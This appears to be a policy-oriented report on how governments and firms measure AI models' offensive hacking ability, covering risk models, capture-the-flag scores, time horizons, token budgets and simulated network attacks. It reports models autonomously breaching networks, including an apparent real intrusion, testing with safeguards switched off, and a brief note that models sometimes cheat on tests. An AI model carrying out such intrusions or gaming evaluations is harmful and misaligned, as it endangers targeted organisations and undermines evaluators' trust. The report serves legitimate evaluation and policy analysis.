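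The agencies responded by shortening their timelines. In a joint statement on 22 June 2026, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) said they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They gave no probabilities and didn't define what would count as a transformation, so nobody will be able to check whether they were right. The statement was meant to get company boards to act, and its advice to install updates faster, replace old systems and limit who has access is good even if the forecast is wrong.

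The NCSC has also continued to make longer forecasts, with projections to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. Its November 2026 news release, *Cyber chief*, warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC rates AI as highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals.

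When the NCSC launched that review on 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials based the warning on the surge in flaws that software makers were finding and fixing, but had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. On 1 December it published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

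### Autonomous attacks: the statements that have dated

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, drew on the work of more than 100 experts. Later events have made two of its statements about autonomous attacks out of date: that nobody had reported one in the real world, and that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 made the first out of date. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI's models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's live systems. No human attacker guided them from one stage to the next.

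On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment that included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. The strongest closed models, whose parameters their developers keep private, completed it in six or seven out of ten attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, completed it in one out of ten. The network was weakly defended, and the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, but the results show that long sequences of steps no longer stop the best models. The NCSC's finding in March that no public model could finish its simulated attack predates these results.

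The NCSC's forecast from May 2025 has held up slightly better. It concerned "advanced" attacks, a term open to dispute, and an event given a three-in-ten chance will sometimes happen. But its unqualified statement that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop" was too strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also judged that AI has mostly made existing methods of attack faster and larger in scale, and that judgement has held up well. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's observation that none of the weaknesses behind the autumn's attacks were new.

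The security consultancy NCC Group found it "reassuring" that AI systems couldn't yet launch fully autonomous attacks. It also gave two better reasons for optimism that don't depend on this limitation. Defenders can use the most capable models openly, while attackers have to hide what they are doing. Defenders also repair the flaws they find, which leaves fewer for attackers.

### How a risk model produces a figure

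A threat assessment that ends in "highly likely" can't be added up or compared with the cost of a defence. A quantitative risk model tries to fix this by splitting the threat into parts that an expert can estimate separately:

Expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The model calculates an attack's chance of success by multiplying together the chance of getting through each essential stage, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones.

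Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 criminal gangs each attempt ten ransomware attacks a year, or 2,000 in total. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Each attempt has a 20% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of gaining control of a machine, a 40% chance of spreading through the network, and a 50% chance of locking the files and getting paid. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of success, so 40 attacks succeed. If each successful attack costs the victim £250,000, the yearly harm is £10 million.

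Now suppose an AI model raises the chance of getting in from 20% to 30% and changes nothing else. The overall chance of success rises from 2% to 3%, resulting in 60 successful attacks and £15 million of harm, an increase of half. The same improvement of ten percentage points adds less harm at stages where attackers already succeed more often. Raising the chance of success at the second stage from 50% to 60% would increase the harm by only a fifth, to £12 million.

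Defenders can use the same arithmetic. If companies respond by dividing up their networks, and the chance of spreading falls from 40% to 20%, the harm drops to £7.5 million, which is less than before the gangs had AI.

Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the seven inputs in the example is 20% too low, the final figure will be about 21% of the true one. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but experts who read the same reports are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

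### SaferAI's nine models

SaferAI, the French organisation that reviewed AISI's methods, has built models of this kind with outside collaborators. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of attack. They range in sophistication from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states, and include ransomware against small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

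For each type, the researchers first used past incidents and expert review to estimate the harm if attackers got no useful help from AI. They then asked how the inputs would change if attackers had a model able to solve a given hacking task and every easier one. The tasks came from two existing collections, Cybench (capture-the-flag tasks) and BountyBench (real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards). Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. After discussing their answers online, the experts estimated again. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and multiplied them to get a spread of possible totals.

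This procedure is hard work for the experts. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one of the nine models, ransomware against small companies, which required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. One expert put an input at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer however difficult the task was.

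For the other eight models, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. On the one model that both humans and AI assessed, the humans predicted much larger increases in harm, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Eight of the nine results therefore rest on a method whose totals were very different from human estimates in the only case where the researchers could compare them.

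With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine models and fell in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the skewed ones in the baseline, and cutting off the high values lowers an average even if AI has no effect. The largest increase was in amateur phishing, although neither set of tasks tests deception. No single input drove all the increases.

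Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The models are more useful for locating disagreements. Someone who thinks the total is too high has to name the input they think is wrong, which is harder to do when the estimate is a phrase like "realistic possibility". An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert estimates to assess power plants. Unlike nuclear engineers, however, people estimating hacking risks have to allow for an opponent who changes methods when the old ones stop working.

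SaferAI won its contract with the British government two months before these models appeared. The notice from DSIT doesn't mention hacking, so it is not evidence that the government paid for them.

### Studies that governments commissioned

Gladstone AI, a small American company, produced *Defense in Depth* (2024), an early and much-criticised study, under a $250,000 contract with the US State Department, after speaking to more than 200 people in government, AI companies and elsewhere. The study warned that AI could be used as a weapon or escape human control, and gave an attack on the North American electricity grid as one example. Its best-known recommendation was for Congress to ban training models with more than a set amount of computing power. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told *TIME* that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt this recommendation.

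The evidence was also open to objection. Gladstone had asked staff at leading AI companies for their private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects in 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone itself described them as informal and probably biased, and readers could not check who had given them or why. The State Department had funded the report, but the report carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the government's views.

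Also in 2024, RAND studied AI and critical infrastructure for the US Department of Homeland Security. According to NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024), the study covered both AI that helps run infrastructure and AI that adversaries use to attack it.

RAND Europe's £348,959 contract with DSIT is mainly about the risk that AI used to help run infrastructure could fail or give attackers a new way in. DSIT wanted methods that government departments and regulators could use, and did not ask for an estimate of the size of the risks. RAND Europe does not appear to have published the results.

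RAND Europe has also published separate work with AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers in an invented crisis in which criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Halfway through, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model, and the ministers lost what influence they had over access to the technology.

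An exercise like this can show what officials would lack in such a crisis, but not how likely the crisis is, because its designers decided that it would happen. The participants spent time arguing about whether they were in a national crisis, since nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They wanted several things in place before a real crisis, including the technical capacity to test models independently.

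## Tests on short hacking tasks

The officials in RAND Europe's exercises wanted their governments to be able to test models independently. The cheapest way to start is with capture-the-flag tasks, the self-contained hacking challenges that DSIT ordered from Rethink Priorities in December 2024. But the scores are easy to misread because they depend on which tasks the testers choose and how much computing effort they allow, as well as on the model.

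### How a capture-the-flag test works

The test designer first builds a target with a weakness in it. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes the usual setup, in which the vulnerable program or network runs in a sealed-off environment and the designer sets the difficulty partly by deciding what to tell the model. The task is easier if the model receives a description of the flaw along with the program's code. With only the code, it has to find the flaw unaided, like an attacker looking for a zero-day.

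The designer then hides the flag, a string of text, where only someone who has exploited the weakness should be able to read it. A model that submits the correct flag has very probably exploited the weakness, although models sometimes cheat. A program checks the flag and marks the attempt as a pass or a fail, so nobody needs to watch the attempt.

The evaluators put the model in an agent harness and set a token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write during one attempt. A token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested ten models on 71 tasks. Each model made five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so in long attempts the harness replaced earlier material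 with a summary. The models received feedback on whether they had solved the task, but not on whether they were getting close.

The usual score is the share of attempts that succeed, but very different models can get the same score. Suppose two models each get five attempts at each of four tasks. The first solves the tasks 3, 3, 2 and 2 times, and the second solves them 5, 5, 0 and 0 times, so both score 50%. McFadyen and colleagues distinguish a model's reach (the share of tasks it solves at least twice) from its reliability (how often it solves the tasks within its reach). The first model has a reach of 100% and a reliability of 50%, while the second has a reach of 50% and a reliability of 100%. An attacker who can keep trying would prefer the model with more reach. On AISI's tasks, newer models had improved on both measures.

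AISI also increasingly reads the transcripts of its tests, partly to catch bugs that would lower a score.

### AISI's four levels

AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. The tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering, attacks on websites, and cryptography. By mid-2026 the suite had 96 tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the breakdown for the 70 that the institute uses for comparisons with older models.

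| Level | What a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little experience of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The labels are rough. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defined apprentice level as less than one year of experience and expert level as "over 10 years". The UK government's press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described expert level as "up to 10 years". The expert level also has only eight tasks, so a model that learns to solve one more of them on every attempt gains 12.5 percentage points.

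### Irregular's single skills and longer scenarios

Irregular, which DSIT first hired under the name Pattern Labs, has two private sets of tests. One consists of "atomic" tasks, each on a single skill such as analysing cryptography or taking apart a network protocol. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes steady improvement on the easy and medium tasks over 18 months. Models took longer to improve on the hard tasks, but their success rate rose from almost zero to roughly 60%, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

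The other set checks whether a model can combine these skills. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the designers start from a real incident and work out what the attacker had to decide at each point. They turn these decisions into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. Then they build a new environment with a similar structure. A test can cover a single task, one branch of the tree, or a whole campaign with several possible routes. Some scenarios include simulated employees, who differ in how easily they are fooled, and monitoring software that reacts to the intruder.

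Irregular records whether a model fails and how, for example by losing track of what it has already done or pursuing a route that leads nowhere. Irregular says models often do well on separate tasks, such as writing code and analysing a network, but fail when they have to put them in order. Its description of the set doesn't include scores, so outsiders can't tell how large this effect is. The firm also admits its measures of how errors build up over a long attempt are still coarse.

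### The rise in scores

In late 2023, the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at AISI's apprentice-level tasks. By 2025, the figure was about 50%. That year AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. A year earlier, no model had completed a task at that level.

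These figures can't be read as a single trend because the token budgets differed. In its April results, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones, so the 73% result came with twenty times the budget of the easier levels. The harness also affects results. AISI once spent two weeks refining a leading model's harness and raised its success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The best harness needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unrefined one to reach a 25% success rate. After a joint testing exercise with other governments' institutes, AISI repeated an earlier finding that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

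Even so, changes in method probably don't explain most of the rise. Success on apprentice-level tasks had already increased more than fivefold by 2025, and older models gain less from a large budget than newer ones do.

### Time horizons

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks, and testers can lower it by adding harder ones. The time horizon, a measure AISI borrowed from the research non-profit METR, uses a more familiar unit, time. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then works out how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model still succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 80%.

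For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. This is how long the expert takes, and the model may take more or less time. The figure applies only to tasks like AISI's and to a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly, and they easily complete others that take people hours.

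If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its length after t months is

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

where h0 is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in months. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Over one year this gives 2^(12/8), or growth of about 2.8 times. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which gives 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9 times. Starting from 16 minutes, the slower rate leads to 45 minutes after a year and the faster one to 94 minutes. After two years, the horizons would be about two hours and nine hours.

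The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software engineering, a related but broader skill, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time with the limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. AISI therefore couldn't tell how long a task would have to be before these models started to fail, and its estimates of their horizons have very wide upper margins. In May 2026 it said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated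 jump or the start of a faster trend.

The human times are uncertain as well. AISI timed people on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. Few people had attempted the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. If the experts' estimates are all too long by the same proportion, the horizons will be too long but the doubling time will not change. If the estimates are too long only for the hardest tasks, progress will look faster than it is.

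### Why the token budget matters

Testers limit the number of tokens a model can use to keep costs down and to treat all models alike. The limit used to make little difference, because a model that hadn't solved a task early on was usually stuck. In a joint study published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular tested whether this was still true. Each ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private tasks, with far higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. They also recorded when each success came, so they could calculate the score under any lower limit.

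Success rates rose with the token budget for all the models. At high budgets, the newer models gained more from further increases than the older ones did. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling added five points, for instance, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (a little over four doublings) would add about 22. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

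A low token limit lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week.

The time horizon is therefore very sensitive to the token budget. For the best models of mid-2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI had no task that long in May. The trend over the preceding year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9. A minister who is told how quickly AI hacking ability doubles should ask how many tokens the testers let the models use.

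A criminal could easily afford the larger budgets. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest came close to $100. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts at $10 each produce two successes, the cost per success is $50. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Cost per success is probably more useful than a success rate for judging whether criminals would bother to use a model.

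METR (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that a plain score is adequate if extra spending hardly changes it, but the measure has to account for spending if more of it raises the score a lot. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports how performance changes with budget.

This makes testing more expensive for evaluators, who need many tasks and several attempts at each. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation of 107 tasks with five attempts each, at up to 50 million tokens per attempt. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, that would cost a little over $5,000 per model, which is not much for a government. The same study found that 20 runs of only 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. Such short runs are less useful for predicting which new tasks the next generation will solve, which is usually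 what a government wants to know.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't withdraw them or stop people from removing the safeguards. Governments therefore want to know how soon open-weight models will match today's best closed models. To measure the lag, AISI finds the closed model that an open-weight model roughly equals and counts the months between their releases.

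GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the most capable open-weight model at hacking when AISI ran the tests. On short tasks, it performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

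How much weaker the open-weight models are depends on how fast horizons grow as well as on the lag in months. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 1.8, and one seven months behind by a factor of 2.8. The actual difference was probably larger, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had moved well above the trend in April and GLM-5.2 had matched only a model from February. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jump.

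The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at the developers' advertised prices. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could give DeepSeek's model many more attempts, which would make up for some of its weakness.

A week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with other models. Besides the simulated company network, UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model receives a known vulnerability in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and has to develop an exploit for it. Unlike capture-the-flag tasks, these tasks show when a model gets partway.

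Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the top stage, at which an attacker can run code of their choice on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was the better of the two open-weight models but significantly below the frontier.

The testers rightly called the assessment preliminary, because Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so its overall rating for hacking ability rested on ExploitBench alone. They had also switched off the safeguards on the American closed models, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks. Removing safeguards is the right way to compare skill, but it exaggerates the advantage a criminal would get from choosing an American model, since the public versions have their safeguards on. Moonshot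 later released Kimi K3's parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

### Objections to short tasks

Short tasks are much tidier than real attacks. In its tests of vulnerability skills, Irregular deliberately removes alternative solutions, such as stealing a user's password, so that a success demonstrates the intended skill. A real attacker would take an easier route if one existed, so the tests exclude some of what makes an attacker effective. Short tasks also guarantee that there is something to find, while a real target may have no flaw within the model's reach. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes tasks in the style of hacking competitions as "harder but often unrealistic".

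Evaluators have responded with longer scenarios and simulated networks, and Irregular has also built a benchmark on real systems. Evaluators could instead have models look for unknown flaws in live software, but Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that this can't replace a fixed test because the results depend on the choice of system, timing and luck, and nobody can reuse a flaw as a fair test after disclosing it. A flaw may also be useless to an attacker if the vulnerable code never runs.

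Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports a related argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair reason not to treat a high score as a forecast of disaster, but it is weak evidence that the scores overstate the models' hacking ability, because criminals need time to adopt a tool and defenders can use the same models.

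Models may also have seen the answers in their training data, for instance in published solutions to old hacking competitions. AISI and Irregular therefore keep their tasks private, and Irregular builds its scenarios from scratch. ExploitBench, which is public, uses only vulnerabilities from after 2023, but that offers limited protection when the models date from 2026. Keeping tasks private works better, although outsiders then can't check their quality.

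The objection that the tasks have become too easy is harder to answer. AISI's suite could barely measure Mythos Preview, and without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the limit and a simple harness so that it can still compare new models with old ones. These conditions hold the models back, which is reasonable for tracking a trend but makes the resulting horizon a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

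By July 2026, several companies were developing replacement tests, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). In late June, Irregular had released a benchmark that tests whether a model can achieve an attacker's aims, such as running code on a remote machine or reaching a restricted network. Harder tests also need a new way to grade difficulty, and Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scoring system that rates a scenario on the reconnaissance, concealment, deception and planning it requires, as well as on finding and exploiting flaws.

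## Tests on simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks of the kind DSIT bought from SpecterOps and Hack The Box, because a model could solve every short task AISI sets and still be unable to break into a company. AISI points out that real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks.

### What a network adds

A short task gives the model a program known to have a flaw. On a network, the model has to choose which machine to examine, keep track of what it finds there and work out how to use it. A detail found in the second hour may not be useful until the tenth. By then, the agent harness may have replaced the early part of the attempt with a summary, and the model can use the detail only if the summary includes it.

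Small weaknesses also matter more in a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 essential steps, and a model has a 95% chance of getting each one right. With one try per step, its chance of finishing is 0.95^32, or 19%. If it can detect a failed step and try once more, again with a 95% chance, its chance of passing each step rises to 99.75% and its chance of finishing rises to 92%. Two models with the same score on short tasks can therefore get very different results on a network if one is better at detecting its own mistakes.

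Irregular has often seen models fail to fix errors they had caused, but newer models do better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model had an average success rate of 59% on the firm's long scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of Irregular's 22 single-skill challenges at least once, but this is an easier standard than an average success rate.

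The firms that build ranges have a commercial reason to recommend them. SpecterOps' product page *Cyber Ranges for AI* argues that short exercises favour models' short-term memory, while large networks require long-term reasoning, "areas where current models struggle". The argument for large networks is sound, but the remark about current models is out of date given AISI's 2026 results.

### AISI's three ranges

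AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* identifies the ninth as the full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

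Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the simulated attack as having seven steps. Both networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. Their designers also deliberately included a vulnerable route for the model to find.

Zero Energy, a much harder target, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The designers listed the likely attackers and what they might try (threat modelling), and experts reviewed the design's security. The aim is to test whether models can find and exploit a route into such a network when nobody has planted one, according to AISI's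 *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

SpecterOps worked on at least two of the three ranges. AISI built Zero Energy with the firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). SpecterOps also quotes a message in which AISI thanks it for "designing and building the cyber ranges" behind AISI's earlier research on multi-step attacks, but doesn't name the ranges. The Last Ones fits SpecterOps's contract for company networks. Cooling Tower is closer to Hack The Box's contract for ranges that imitate infrastructure, so Hack The Box may have built it.

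### How partial progress is scored

On The Last Ones, AISI counts the steps a model completes as well as its full runs. McFadyen and colleagues express the number of completed steps as a share of all 32, so a model that stops after step 16 scores 50%. As with the short tasks, the model doesn't see its partial score. Seeing it would help the model by confirming that it was on the right route.

The step count measures progress along one particular route, and the steps may differ in difficulty and in how useful they are to an attacker. An attacker who gets halfway might already be able to copy a customer list but not yet be able to shut the company down.

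A range without a planted route is harder to score this way because two models may take different routes through it. It also lacks the worked solution that DSIT required from suppliers to show that each task was possible. Until a model or person gets through, testers can't tell whether a model failed because it is weak or because the network is secure.

### Results on the first two ranges

In March 2026 the NCSC reported that no public model could finish its simulated attack on a company. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, finished The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

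The three complete runs account for most of the difference between those averages. They contributed 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, and the other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps each. When Mythos Preview failed, it usually got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did. The three complete runs would matter more than the average to an attacker who needs to reach the end.

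Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office systems, so, as AISI noted, the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the ranges, completing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that a large jump in ability doesn't always require a new model release. If a government tests a model only once, the result may therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

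AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on these ranges, twice its largest budget for short tasks. In April, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens could probably have got further with it.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had compromised the hardened network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although, according to Thesis9, AISI cautioned that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

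GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to Constantin, its median time was 15.4 hours, down from 42.6, and its median cost was $168, down from $429. Headlines focused on its best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build one. A comparison with human hackers would require people to attempt the same network.

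AISI reports that the models also used methods it had not seen on its ranges before. They treated the network as an open research problem, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. On The Last Ones, a model could succeed by recognising weaknesses that the designers had left for it. Zero Energy's designers had tried to leave none, so success there is better evidence that a model could get into a network that nobody had designed to be hacked.

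AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to give both models the highest cybersecurity rating in its safety framework, "Critical". One criterion for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The conditions were easier in several ways than those a real attacker would face. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security work and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. These measures reduce the immediate danger, but they won't restrain an open-weight model that reaches the same level, and open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months.

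AISI also made a mistake setting up the network, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login details, but AISI treats their starting position as equivalent to an attacker already having a foothold. The test is therefore weaker evidence about breaking in from outside than about moving through a network afterwards. Real attackers do sometimes start with a foothold, though. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model building on the progress another had made against a target, which saved time and money.

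Some of the other simplifications could have made the test harder. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but fewer possible ways in and nobody to deceive. They also had no internet access during the test.

### How much ten attempts can show

Six successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 60%, but the true rate could be very different. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k successes in ten is

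P(k) = [10! / (k! × (10 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

If the true success rate is exactly 60%, the chance of exactly six successes in ten attempts is 25%. Ten attempts would produce four or fewer successes, or eight or more, about a third of the time.

The plausible values of the true rate, p, are those at which six successes would not be surprising. If p were 26%, the chance of six or more successes would be about 2.5%, and if p were 88%, the chance of six or fewer would also be about 2.5%. The range from 26% to 88% is the 95% confidence interval. The same calculation gives the following intervals for the other results.

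| Model | Range | Complete runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

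The success counts alone don't establish that the newer Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at The Last Ones. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a difference of three or more 37% of the time. The step counts contain more information, which is one reason to record them.

More attempts would narrow the intervals. Sixty successes in 100 would give an interval of about 50–70%. The NCSC reported that a full attempt at its simulated attack cost about £65, so 100 attempts would cost about £6,500. Newer models may cost more to run, but the expense would still be small for a government that paid £999,600 for a set of ranges.

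The wide intervals don't matter much for some decisions. An attacker who can retry without consequences needs only one success, and even a model with a true success rate of 26% would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

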